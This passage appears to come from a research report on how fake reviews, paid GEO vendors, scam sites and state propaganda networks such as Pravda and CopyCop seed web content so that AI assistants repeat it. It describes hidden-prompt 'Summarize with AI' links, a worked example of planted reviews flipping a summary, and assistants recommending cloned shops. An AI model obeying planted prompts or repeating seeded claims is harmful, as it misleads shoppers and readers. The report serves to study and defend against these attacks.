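A shop could avoid much of this trouble by removing fake reviews first, but neither people nor general-purpose models are good at recognising them. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. People were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Seven language models scored between 35.6% and 50%.

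The models mostly failed by labelling fake reviews as real. On average, they caught only 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for people. Grok-3 labelled every review as real and so scored exactly 50%. o1 recognised about 1% of the reviews it had written. DeepSeek-R1 caught 31% of the fakes but also labelled 61% of the real reviews as fake.

People were better at spotting fakes with high ratings, apparently because they distrusted glowing praise. A rival's fake complaint might therefore be harder for people to spot than a seller's fake praise. The models were more likely to miss longer fakes, and fake reviews on Amazon tend to be long. The study used only 50 reviews and models from early 2025, so it is a weak guide to what current models can do. Meng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a specially trained detector did well, and other studies in which detectors struggled with text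 from an unfamiliar model.

Jin and colleagues had 20 people judge samples of their added text. The judges suspected manipulation in 98.5% of the meaningless strings but only 18.4% of the review-style texts, not much more than the 12% for untouched listings.

There is little evidence on whether assistants discount suspicious reviews without being told to. None of the main experiments varied the number of fake reviews or told the model which reviewers had bought the product or received payment. Schuster and colleagues didn't test product reviews, but they found that repetition could make models prefer less credible sources, which suggests that models might not discount repeated praise. Research on buyers is also at an early stage. Nguyen and Schneider (*In Summary*, 2026) have proposed experiments on summaries that agree or disagree with the surrounding reviews, but have not yet reported results.

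### A worked example with a toaster

Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy purchase verification. The example below uses invented numbers to show what such verification could achieve in a summary that works roughly like Amazon's.

Suppose a toaster has 100 genuine reviews averaging 3.8 stars. Twenty mention durability, eight favourably and twelve unfavourably, so 40% of those are positive. If the summariser rates a feature as negative below 45%, positive above 55% and mixed in between, buyers would read that customers complain about the toaster's durability.

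The seller now plants ten five-star reviews that all praise the product's durability. The star average rises only to 3.9, because the planted reviews are 9% of the total. But they are a third of the 30 reviews that mention durability. Eighteen of those 30 (60%) are now favourable, and the summary changes from negative to positive.

Suppose the shop gives less weight to people who didn't buy the toaster there. Of the 20 genuine reviewers who mentioned durability, 15 were verified buyers (six favourable, nine unfavourable) and five were not (two favourable, three unfavourable). If an unverified review counts as one-fifth of a verified one and none of the planted reviewers bought the toaster, the favourable reviews have a weight of 6 + 0.4 + 2 = 8.4 out of a total of 18. That makes 47%, so the summary would call opinions mixed. The table shows the share of favourable reviews under different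 rules:

| Planted reviews | All count equally | Unverified count one-fifth | Unverified ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Ten by people who didn't buy the toaster | 60% | 47% | 40% |
| Ten by people who bought it and got a refund | 60% | 63% | 64% |

In the last row, weighting makes the result slightly worse because the planted reviewers count as verified buyers, while some honest customers who bought the toaster elsewhere lose influence. This is a serious weakness because, according to Zhai and Ching, people who write fake Amazon reviews usually buy the product and get a refund.

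The shop could instead count near-identical reviews as one. If the ten planted reviews were all alike, only nine of 21 reviews (43%) would be favourable, and the summary would be negative again whether or not the reviewers had bought the toaster. But a seller could get around this rule by asking a language model to write ten differently worded reviews.

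## Case reports of paid promotion and fraud, and the rules against them

Experiments can show that planted text would change an answer, but not that anyone is planting it. The evidence that people are doing so comes mainly from GEO companies' advertisements, one test purchase, Reddit moderators, and security firms that look for scams in assistants' answers. Most of these sources have something to sell or a community to defend, and few of them could trace a planted page into an answer.

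### What GEO companies offer

Liu and colleagues searched for GEO companies between January 2025 and March 2026, using three search engines, the code-sharing site GitHub and the Chinese second-hand marketplace GooFish. They found 13 that explicitly offered to influence AI answers, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-speaking one. Entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in the Chinese market, and from $29 a month (Otterly AI) to $2,500 a month (seoClarity) in the English-speaking one. Some companies claimed a handful of clients and one claimed more than 800, but the researchers didn't verify these numbers or test whether the services worked.

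According to a table in the paper, all 13 companies write or rewrite content for clients, and ten monitor what assistants say about them. Six also advertise seeding, which means posting content on sites such as Sohu, Toutiao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The totals in the paper's text are different, with only three companies listed for seeding, perhaps because only three describe where they post.

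All six companies that advertise seeding are Chinese, but other companies may do it without advertising it. Wen and colleagues studied the websites and technical blogs of four companies: Goodie, AirOps, Profound and AthenaHQ. In the routine they describe, a language model guesses what buyers might ask and writes a post to match each question, and the company then distributes the posts on outside platforms such as Reddit. The Fudan table, however, lists Profound as offering no seeding.

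A company can also publish a "best of" list on its own site, with its own product at the top. Germain's hot-dog ranking was a joke version of such a list. These lists closely match questions like "What are the best antivirus programs?", and Wan and colleagues found that matching the question closely made a text more persuasive to models than including references did.

A cruder method targets the assistant directly. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links that carry hidden prompts. Someone who clicks on one expects a summary, but the hidden prompt is also meant to steer the assistant towards recommending a particular company. Unlike planted evidence, this kind of prompt injection doesn't depend on a search engine finding it.

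In China, AI assistants allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products in 2026 after a GEO campaign. Wen and colleagues take this case from the OECD's AI Incident Monitor, which collects news reports, so its entries are more useful as leads than as evidence. The promotion network that Tang and colleagues mapped and a small purchase by the Fudan team are better documented.

### Thirteen posts for $14

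Liu and colleagues made up a laboratory technique, "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography", and statistics about it, including a resolution of 0.37 micrometres. They checked that the ten assistants and three search engines returned no information about it. Then they approached a GEO vendor, posing as researchers who wanted a recent publication to be more visible in AI answers.

The vendor said it rewrites clients' material as posts and publishes them through its channels. It asked which assistants the team wanted to reach and offered a self-service plan for $70 and a managed one for $140 a year. The team chose the cheapest option, a $14 package for the Chinese web.

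The payment went through at 18:16, and by 18:44 the vendor had delivered 13 public posts: five on Sohu, four on Toutiao, two on the news platform Yidianzixun, and one each on Zhihu and CSDN. The researchers opened every page without logging in, then started asking about PedoSAT. At 19:44, 88 minutes after the payment, Doubao cited one of the Sohu articles and repeated some of the invented details.

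The posts cost just over a dollar each, and the vendor had little time in 28 minutes to find out whether the technique existed. The vendor used accounts that had already published material for unrelated industries, so the $14 paid for access to established accounts as well as the writing. Four of the five sites were among those that the team's earlier map showed assistants had cited often.

The purchase links a payment to a public post and that post to an answer, which is rare in this field. But it involved one vendor, one topic and one confirmed assistant, and the researchers present it as a single case, not a success rate. The topic was also easy because it had no competing pages, so the $14 is only the price of publishing a claim. Getting a claim into an answer on a popular subject may cost far more.

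### Supplement sellers on Reddit

In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about self-experimentation and health treatments, say that companies selling peptides (short chains of amino acids) and hormone replacement therapy have been secretly spamming the forum so that chatbots will pick up the posts. Zhang and colleagues had simulated this kind of attack on supplement questions, and it produced a mention in about one report in ten.

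The spam is hard to recognise. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, many of the accounts look like ordinary users with long posting histories, and some may belong to real people who receive money or other incentives. One moderator said spotting them had largely become "pattern recognition". The moderators eventually changed the subreddit's policy because the marketing was coordinated and bad advice on the subject can injure people. They still have to enforce the policy carefully, since a genuine enthusiast who keeps praising one peptide can look much like a paid promoter.

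Moderators see posts and accounts every day, so their testimony is good evidence of the spam itself, but they can't see the contracts behind it or what a chatbot retrieves. A peptide seller would have a reason to spam a large forum even without chatbots, because posts there also reach human customers. The case's entry in the incident monitor, OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of the press coverage and adds no independent evidence.

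Reddit has a financial interest in keeping out stealth marketing. OpenAI and Google pay for its content, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*, and they presumably do so because it contains real opinions. Reddit now uses AI to look for stealth marketing. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's AI tools cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. These figures cover all spam and fake votes, so they don't measure how much marketing aimed at chatbots remains.

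Otterly AI, a GEO company and the $29-a-month provider in the Fudan survey, built four subreddits for a 60-day experiment and supplied the engagement in them itself. The company says in *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) that Reddit removed all four for content manipulation, along with 240 posts that had collected 474 AI citations. Running the subreddits itself did not protect the company. Reddit evidently enforces its rules to some extent, but Otterly had published a description of its method, so the case is weak evidence of Reddit's chances of catching a company that keeps quiet. Citations may also continue after a post is removed, since assistants in the Fudan experiment went on citing some posts for days after their deletion.

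### Fake shops in shopping answers

Researchers investigating fraud start with an assistant's answers rather than with a campaign. They ask the assistant where to shop or log in, then check whether the links it gives are safe. This measures the danger to users fairly directly, but it doesn't show how a bad link got into the answer.

Podqi, a company that sells counterfeit protection to brands, ran the largest of these tests. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the questions included which websites were best for buying a brand and whether it shipped internationally. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

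Those percentages include answers that warned the shopper. In *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, Antipov (2026) reports that about 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site. Of these, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% advised against it. The assistants therefore recommended a risky shop in roughly 5% of all answers, which is a better measure of the harm than the 9%. Of the three assistants, ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site.

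Podqi's "risky" category also includes abandoned web addresses, alongside shops that impersonated a brand and sellers of suspected counterfeits. An abandoned address is dangerous because a fraudster can register it later and inherit the recommendation, but before that happens nobody has planted anything.

Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, at 16% of answers. Sometimes the assistant made up a regional site for a brand that had none. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones, which fits the idea of a data void.

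The rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, which is a reason not to treat any of these figures as stable. Podqi also wrote the questions itself and has no data on how many real shoppers clicked on such links or lost money. Google and OpenAI told reporters they were still improving accuracy and protection against scams, while Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests.

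The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its new owner, Next, closed the separate website, but people still search for the name. Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found that ChatGPT was linking to cloned Russell & Bromley shops, which took orders and payment details and delivered nothing. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the language model, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). A simpler explanation is that, with no official site left, a search for the brand's bags could easily return a clone built to fool ordinary shoppers. But this doesn't explain why ChatGPT also linked to a clone of the furnishings retailer Dunelm, whose official site is still running.

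### Phishing pages and false support numbers

In June 2026, Netcraft, a security company that sells protection against online impersonation, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of several large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports that about 50 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained malicious links. Of the 20,706 links given, 0.28% were malicious. Perplexity again did worst. In one case, Copilot's first link led to a phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo's login page to steal passwords.

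This is much lower than Podqi's 9%, but the two companies counted different things. Netcraft counted only links to live pages that attackers controlled, and it asked about big brands with well-established sites. Podqi also included small brands, counterfeit sellers and dead addresses. Netcraft's figure is more relevant to someone who only wants to log in to a large bank, and a risk of one or two in a hundred is still high for a question with a single correct answer.

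The cause of the errors seems to have changed. In 2025 Netcraft tested assistants without web search and found that 34% of the sites they named didn't belong to the right brand. Many were unregistered or unused addresses that the model had made up. Some bad links already came from the live web. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes how Perplexity put a fake Wells Fargo page, hosted free on Google Sites, above the real one. By 2026 the malicious links came mostly from the live web.

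The 2026 results show that malicious pages reach assistants' answers, but they don't confirm, as Netcraft concludes, that criminals are using GEO. A phishing page built for victims of ordinary search or email scams could appear in an assistant's results by accident. Netcraft also cites the Fudan test of spam sites as evidence that pages designed for AI succeed where ordinary spam fails, but the specially designed pages in that test competed only with one another.

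Intent is clearer with fake support numbers than with cloned shops. A cloned shop can make money from any visitor, but a page that pairs a company's name with a stranger's phone number is useful only if someone finds it when looking up the company's number. Gizmodo describes a report by the AI security company Aurascape on scammers who got Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews to list their numbers as the official contacts for well-known companies. People who called expecting Apple's support line, for example, would have reached the scammers. Fraudsters had done the same to ordinary Google results for years, so the planted pages might have been meant for both ordinary search and AI assistants.

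According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), Israeli experts described a more recent campaign, Dark Sourcery, in September 2026 as an effort to get false phone numbers, email addresses and links into the answers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers say the attackers did this deliberately, whereas Podqi and Netcraft only counted bad links. The campaign also resembles the fake after-sales hotlines that Tang and colleagues found in China.

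Podqi, Netcraft and Aurascape all sell protection against the threats they report, so readers have reason to check what each headline figure includes. Their findings are still worth considering because few others run such tests.

### The rules on paid praise

Cloned shops and phishing pages are clearly illegal whether or not an AI assistant is involved, but the people who run them are hard to find. The legality of paid promotion is less clear. The rules that apply to it mostly predate generative engine optimization (GEO) and deal with fake reviews and hidden advertising.

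| Rules | What they forbid | Who enforces them | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's spam policies (AI wording from May 2026) | Manipulating search rankings or Google's AI answers | Google | Lower ranking or removal from Google |
| US rule on reviews and testimonials (October 2024) | Writing, buying or selling fake reviews; passing off a company's own review site as independent | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), through the courts | More than $50,000 per violation |
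| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (April 2025) | Submitting or commissioning fake reviews, hiding that a reviewer received an incentive, or helping others to do so | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and others | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (review rules from May 2022) | Submitting or commissioning false reviews or endorsements | National consumer authorities | In coordinated cross-border cases, a maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
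| Chinese advertising and competition law | Advertising that readers can't recognise as such; false publicity, including fake reviews | Market regulators | Up to 2 million yuan for false publicity |

The bans on fake reviews apply whether a person or a program reads the review first. It would be illegal in the US, the UK and the EU for an antivirus maker to pay people who have never used its software to praise it on Reddit as satisfied customers, even if the company's only aim was to influence ChatGPT.

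A paid article that ranks five antivirus programs differs from a fake review because it doesn't have to pretend to come from a customer. British and EU law separately forbid companies to pay for editorial coverage without making the payment clear. In the US, the FTC can treat such undisclosed payments as deceptive under its general powers. A "best of" list on the maker's own site is usually allowed if readers can see whose site it is. A maker that sets up a site called "Independent Antivirus Reviews" and ranks itself first breaks the American rule.

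China's advertising rules leave a gap for GEO. Since May 2023, anyone who promotes a product through shared experiences or reviews with a shopping link has had to mark the post as an advertisement. A GEO article doesn't need a link, because it works if an assistant repeats the product's name. The general duty to make advertising recognisable still applies, but a regulator first has to show that the article is an advertisement. The law is stricter on health, and forbids websites to present advertisements for medical treatment or health foods as health information. That would cover advertisements for some of the supplements and private hospitals in the trade that Tang and colleagues describe.

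Enforcement has been modest, and the best-known cases don't involve AI answers. In 2019, before its review rule existed, the FTC accused Cure Encapsulations, a seller of weight-loss supplements, of paying a website to write Amazon reviews. The settlement was for $12.8 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend it once the company paid $50,000 and some overdue taxes. In December 2025 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the new rule. Google promised the CMA in January 2025 that it would act against fake reviews and the businesses that benefit from them, and Amazon did the same in June 2025. Both investigations had begun under older law.

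Google can act faster than a regulator and needs less proof, since it only has to decide that a page is spam. But its policy protects only its own products. A page that Google removes can still appear in answers from an assistant that uses another index, and Google cannot control what Doubao cites.

### Labels, audits and the problem of proof

Wen and colleagues argue that existing disclosure rules fail when advertising reaches readers through an assistant. They want lawmakers to extend the rules to the assistant's answer, so that hidden commercial influence in it could count as deceptive marketing.

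The proposed label would respond to sponsorship tags, affiliate links (which earn the publisher a commission) and machine-readable information about funding. It would appear only if the page with the signal was given to the model or supported an important claim in the answer. It would also tell readers that a commercial tie doesn't make a statement false. Before introducing labels, companies would test different wordings to see whether people understood them and whether the labels made people trust accurate statements less.

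Liu and colleagues explain why such labels would be hard to apply reliably. A cited page might be ordinary publicity, conventional SEO or paid GEO, and the answer shows only the page's address, not who paid for it or who owns the account. The 13 PedoSAT posts looked like any others on those sites, and the researchers knew the posts were paid for because they had bought them.

Wen and colleagues note that companies that hide their commercial motives tend to do better than those that advertise openly. Their proposal to label only the clear cases could worsen this problem. An antivirus maker that properly marks its sponsored article would get a warning beside its name, while a rival that buys 13 unmarked posts would get none. The researchers also want platforms to rank undisclosed promotion lower or exclude it, which would restore the balance, but platforms would have to recognise the promotion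 first.

They also argue that labels would still be needed even with better filtering. Filters might remove false or low-quality text before it reaches the model, but commercial promotion is often accurate and within the rules, so it would pass. Readers would still not know that someone had paid for it.

Their second proposal is regular auditing, which doesn't require judging individual pages. An auditor would ask several assistants the same questions every day for two weeks and then weekly, recording the answers and citations. The researchers estimate the cost at $50 to $300. The auditor could then spot a sudden jump in a site's share of citations, or a brand that appears in many answers soon after a burst of similar posts, and see how long the effect lasts, which single tests can't show. Wen and colleagues would also like assistant companies to report which sites are eligible for retrieval.

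An audit can't show who paid, since an honest product launch also produces a burst of similar articles. But a regulator could use one to decide where to look. Unlike outside researchers, the FTC and the CMA can require a GEO vendor to hand over its client list and invoices.

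## Records of state campaigns that seed the web

Outsiders can rarely see who ordered a piece of propaganda, so investigators use four kinds of evidence. Contracts and other internal documents are usually the best. A platform that closes a group of accounts can use data nobody else has, such as login records. Technical traces, such as shared servers, can link websites to each other and to a company. Inference from how a campaign behaves is the weakest kind.

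Technical traces can identify who runs a site but reveal little about the operator's purpose. Investigators know which company built the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites, for example, but they have only inferred that the network is meant to influence language models.

### From local news to Portal Kombat

VIGINUM, the French government agency that looks for foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. Its *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 related websites. The oldest group, 147 sites created from 2013 on, carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 sites, for Russian speakers in Ukraine, followed in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion. Five sites aimed at France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking countries began publishing in June 2023, with "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses.

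A program copied posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translated them where necessary and published them on these sites around the clock. The sites produced no original articles. One translation rendered the surname of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column".

DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) traces how one story spread. The website of Radio Prima, a Belgian station that normally covers entertainment, reported that President Zelenskyy had described the front as "catastrophic" in a call with Belgium's prime minister. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, which probably never happened. On 3 February 2026, nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites carried the story in a total of eleven languages. Anyone who searched for the call could have found many pages,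 all based on one short article.

In a second report, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, Crimea. Old copies of some sites had TigerWeb's logo at the bottom, and others had an email address belonging to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. This is good technical evidence of who built the network, but the evidence linking it to the Russian state is weaker. VIGINUM noticed similarities with Inforos, a network that the US attributes to Russian military intelligence, and suggested that TigerWeb might be working for an unidentified client. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and Shevchenko in July 2025.

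### Counting the articles

The American Sunlight Project estimated in early 2025 that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, which is the best-known figure for its output. It counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, multiplied the average of 213 per site by the 97 sites it knew of, and scaled the result up to a year.

Ten sites is a small sample for a network whose sites publish at such different rates. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the estimate would have been about 2 million. But the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined. The Project thought its estimate was too low.

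Later accounts presented the projection as a count. For example, Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes 3.6 million articles to 2024. A newer archive from CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network, doesn't support this. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that the archive held 15.0 million articles on 28 October 2026, including 6.8 million from 2025 and 5.2 million from 2026, which leaves only about 3 million for 2023 and 2024 combined. CheckFirst removed possible duplicates, so a different method might give a higher total, but 3.6 million looks too high for 2024 and is far too low for 2025.

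| Source | Period | Articles | Articles a day (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGINUM, five sites | 23 June to 19 September 2023 | 152,464 | 1,700 |
| American Sunlight Project, estimate | One year, projected from early 2025 | 3.6 million | 10,000 |
| Nelly P. | 2025 | 6.8 million | 18,600 |
| Nelly P. | 1 January to 28 October 2026 | 5.2 million | 17,300 |

The network continued to operate despite exposure and sanctions. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) found that it had expanded within weeks of VIGINUM's report. Nelly P. describes it as still growing, which is true of the total, but the daily rate seems to have levelled off since 2025.

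Counts of the sites also differ. CheckFirst lists 88 websites in 47 languages, but in April 2026 DFRLab reported more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages. DFRLab may have counted web addresses, since the American Sunlight Project found that 182 addresses led to only 97 distinct sites. The language figure is harder to explain, though DFRLab had earlier given a similar number for the countries and regions the network targets.

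### Few readers, many links

Few people seem to read the network's sites and channels. The American Sunlight Project found that the site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

The American site was new, however, so its traffic understates the network's audience. The five Pravda sites that VIGINUM examined averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. That is few for a site that publishes hundreds of articles a day, but too many to say that the network had no human readers.

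People also come across the network through links on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to it on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 of the links, the Ukrainian 580 and the English 133. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* documents hundreds of other web pages that cite the network.

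DFRLab sees signs of a strategy to shape the historical record of the war, but the data hardly prove it. The most frequently linked site was Crimea News, which dates from 2013, and a Wikipedia editor who needed a source on a regional election could have chosen it in good faith. In the Ukrainian edition, many of the pages with links to the network were about Russian military losses, an odd subject for a Kremlin campaign to promote. The count also doesn't show who added the links. They could still help the network, because assistants often cite Wikipedia and some readers follow its footnotes.

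The network's pages have also reached the archives that developers use for training. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny share of the archive, which adds roughly 2 billion pages a month, but the pages could matter more on subjects that few others write about.

DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, had memorised propaganda from the archive by giving it the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Being in the archive is evidently not enough for a text to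 be memorised. The researchers couldn't properly test Pravda articles because most are newer than the model's training data.

### Are language models the target?

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the Pravda network was meant for machines partly from its huge output and poor usability. It also noted that Russian propagandists spend substantial sums when they want a human audience, as RT did with Tenet Media in the United States, and that the Pravda sites appeared in 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT.

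The timing is the weakest part of the argument, because the Pravda sites look more like a continuation of an old business than a response to a new technology. TigerWeb was mass-producing sites long before ChatGPT, and in November 2018 it registered 30 in a few minutes. The sites aimed at Ukraine, which VIGINUM says work the same way as the Pravda sites, started in April 2022.

Ordinary search ranking could explain much of the rest. TigerWeb sells search optimisation, and VIGINUM found that the French Pravda site didn't rank near the top of Google for broad searches such as "France Ukraine" but came first for "leader palestine syndicate". Few pages compete for such an odd phrase, so publishing thousands of articles on passing events is a sensible way to catch similar searches. Assistants also run narrow searches, so a network built to catch such searches on Google could end up in chatbots'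 answers without anyone having planned it.

DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes the network's copying as an effort to get round sanctions and reach a wider audience. The sites' main sources include RIA Novosti and RT, whose own output the EU restricts.

Cheap automation may also account for the volume. Once a program can copy and translate articles, another site costs almost nothing, so its owner doesn't need a strong reason to create it. The American Sunlight Project found no articles specific to Basque communities on the Basque-language site. If TigerWeb has a client, it could also easily report millions of articles as an achievement, whether or not anyone read them. This last explanation is a guess, because VIGINUM couldn't find a client.

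These motives can coexist. The Project wrote only that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, accused the network of "deliberately infiltrating" the data that chatbots retrieve, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). By April 2026 DFRLab considered the network "almost certainly" intended to shape models' answers.

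Claims about these campaigns have strengthened more than the evidence for them. DFRLab noted that the English-language site has files that guide crawlers to its pages, which helps explain how those pages got into Common Crawl. But ordinary publishers use the same files to get into Google, so the files don't prove intent. A chatbot's use of the material doesn't prove it either. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) attributes such answers largely to data voids, which would have the same effect whatever the sites' owners intended.

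The clearest public statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. According to The Decoder, he told a conference that the more diverse the information is, the more it influences training and "the future AI". But investigators associate Dougan with CopyCop, a different network of fake news sites. His remark shows that by early 2025 someone in Russian propaganda had the idea of influencing AI training, but it doesn't show whether TigerWeb shared that idea.

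Even if TigerWeb didn't build the network to reach chatbots, it may value reaching them now. Since early 2025, its managers have been able to read in Western reports that chatbots pick up their articles.

### A plan in leaked files

The evidence of intent is much stronger for the Social Design Agency, a private Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files on the agency's "Project 2026", a plan to use Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence how people understand politics and how chatbots describe it. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the 73 files include proposals, internal chats and technical material from 2023 to 2026.

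The agency carried out at least part of the plan. UNITED24 Media's *Russia infiltrates AI and search engines with massive fabricated news network* names three sites with altered Russian-language copies of Wikipedia articles about Armenia. Their hosting company later blocked the sites.

Reports disagree about how far the German part of the project had progressed. UNITED24 Media reports that, according to one document, the agency had already created about 200,000 web pages, while InternetUA describes them as planned. Even an internal claim that the pages existed would need checking, since a contractor has reason to exaggerate its progress. The plan also included editing 100 articles a month and "training" six AI platforms with them. It isn't clear what "training" means here, because an outsider can't normally retrain a company's model.

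Documents obtained by the news outlet Delfi Estonia also tie the agency to Russia's Presidential Administration, according to VSquare. Together, these files are stronger evidence than anything published about Pravda's purpose. They make it more plausible that other Russian contractors have the same aim, but they concern a different company.

### How CopyCop produces its articles

CopyCop is a network of sites that rewrite articles, imitate news outlets and spread stories for a pro-Russian operation called Storm-1516. Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s trolls return with AI-powered media fakes* (2025) reports that the network launched more than 200 new sites in 2025 with backing from Russian military intelligence.

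Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, worked out how CopyCop's French articles were made. They compared 2,646 of these articles, published on 84 sites between December 2024 and December 2025, with 2,385 articles from the French mainstream press. They then had a language model search the CopyCop articles for traces of the instructions used to produce them.

Fifty of the 84 sites had at least one such trace. In 115 articles, the model that wrote the text had left comments on its task. In 81 it had adopted a persona, typically an expert with over 30 years of experience, and 42 contained stray English. These add up to 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. The stray English is weaker evidence because some of it could come from a website template.

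One article, about Jeffrey Epstein, contained a ten-point checklist in which the model reported how well it had followed its instructions. These included rewriting an existing article in French, removing any mention of other media, condemning President Macron, Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military leadership, and praising Putin. The model wrote that an instruction about France's economic problems didn't apply because the original article hadn't mentioned the economy, but it had added some economic criticism anyway.

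Icard and colleagues take this as proof that the operators used a fixed set of instructions throughout. The complete list of instructions comes from only one article, but the rest of the collection fits it fairly well. On average, 11% of the sentences in CopyCop articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in the mainstream press. About 10% of CopyCop articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the mainstream press. One CopyCop article claimed that Macron's government had made the economy worse by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

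The researchers also tried to identify which models wrote the articles. Language models tend to change AI-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it, so the team had seven models rewrite the articles and measured the changes. The results supported an earlier attribution to Meta's Llama 3 family and suggested that the operators had also used models from the French company Mistral.

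The checklist shows that the operators used AI to write propaganda, but it contains no instruction about chatbots or search engines. Removing the names of other media could still make the articles more effective in AI search, because two CopyCop rewrites of the same article might pass for independent reports. A Pravda article, by contrast, normally lists its source at the bottom, so a careful reader or program can see that twenty copies have one origin.

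CopyCop also spreads original material. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, found that CopyCop amplifies the Foundation to Battle Injustice, "a known Russian influence front", and that two CopyCop sites carried articles, probably written by people, attacking targets such as the French government and Ursula von der Leyen. This approach depends less on volume than Pravda's does. A few tailored accusations can start under the name of a respectable-sounding foundation, and other sites can then repeat them. At first, nobody else has written about an invented accusation, which gives it the same advantage that the invented topics had in the live tests.

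### Chinese and Israeli campaigns

Boliński (2026), in *Kreml, Hasbara i chatboty*, accuses Israeli as well as Russian propaganda operations of producing thousands of articles a day that chatbots then use. As in the dispute over Pravda, output and purpose are separate questions, because a large number of articles wouldn't by itself prove that a government had ordered them or meant them for chatbots.

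In China, public relations firms run a group of websites called Glassbridge that distributes state media under other names. Google's threat researchers identified the operation in 2024. DFRLab found many Glassbridge pages in Common Crawl, but those it checked contained no article text, because the sites load their articles with a script that runs in the reader's browser and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. This suggests that the sites weren't designed mainly to get into training data.

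The press releases on Glassbridge sites don't have this problem. In one, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War, and Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce the text almost word for word. But companies send press releases to many sites at once, so the model may have learned it somewhere else.

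## Audits of how often chatbots repeat state propaganda

A seeding campaign affects AI search only if its claims turn up in answers. Researchers audit chatbots for this by asking them a fixed set of questions and coding each answer, for instance as repeating a false claim or debunking it. Audits published between March 2025 and December 2026, most of them about Russia's war in Ukraine, gave headline rates from 5% to 71%. Most of the spread seems to come from differences in which questions the auditors asked and what they counted, though the chatbots also changed over that time.

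### NewsGuard's one in three

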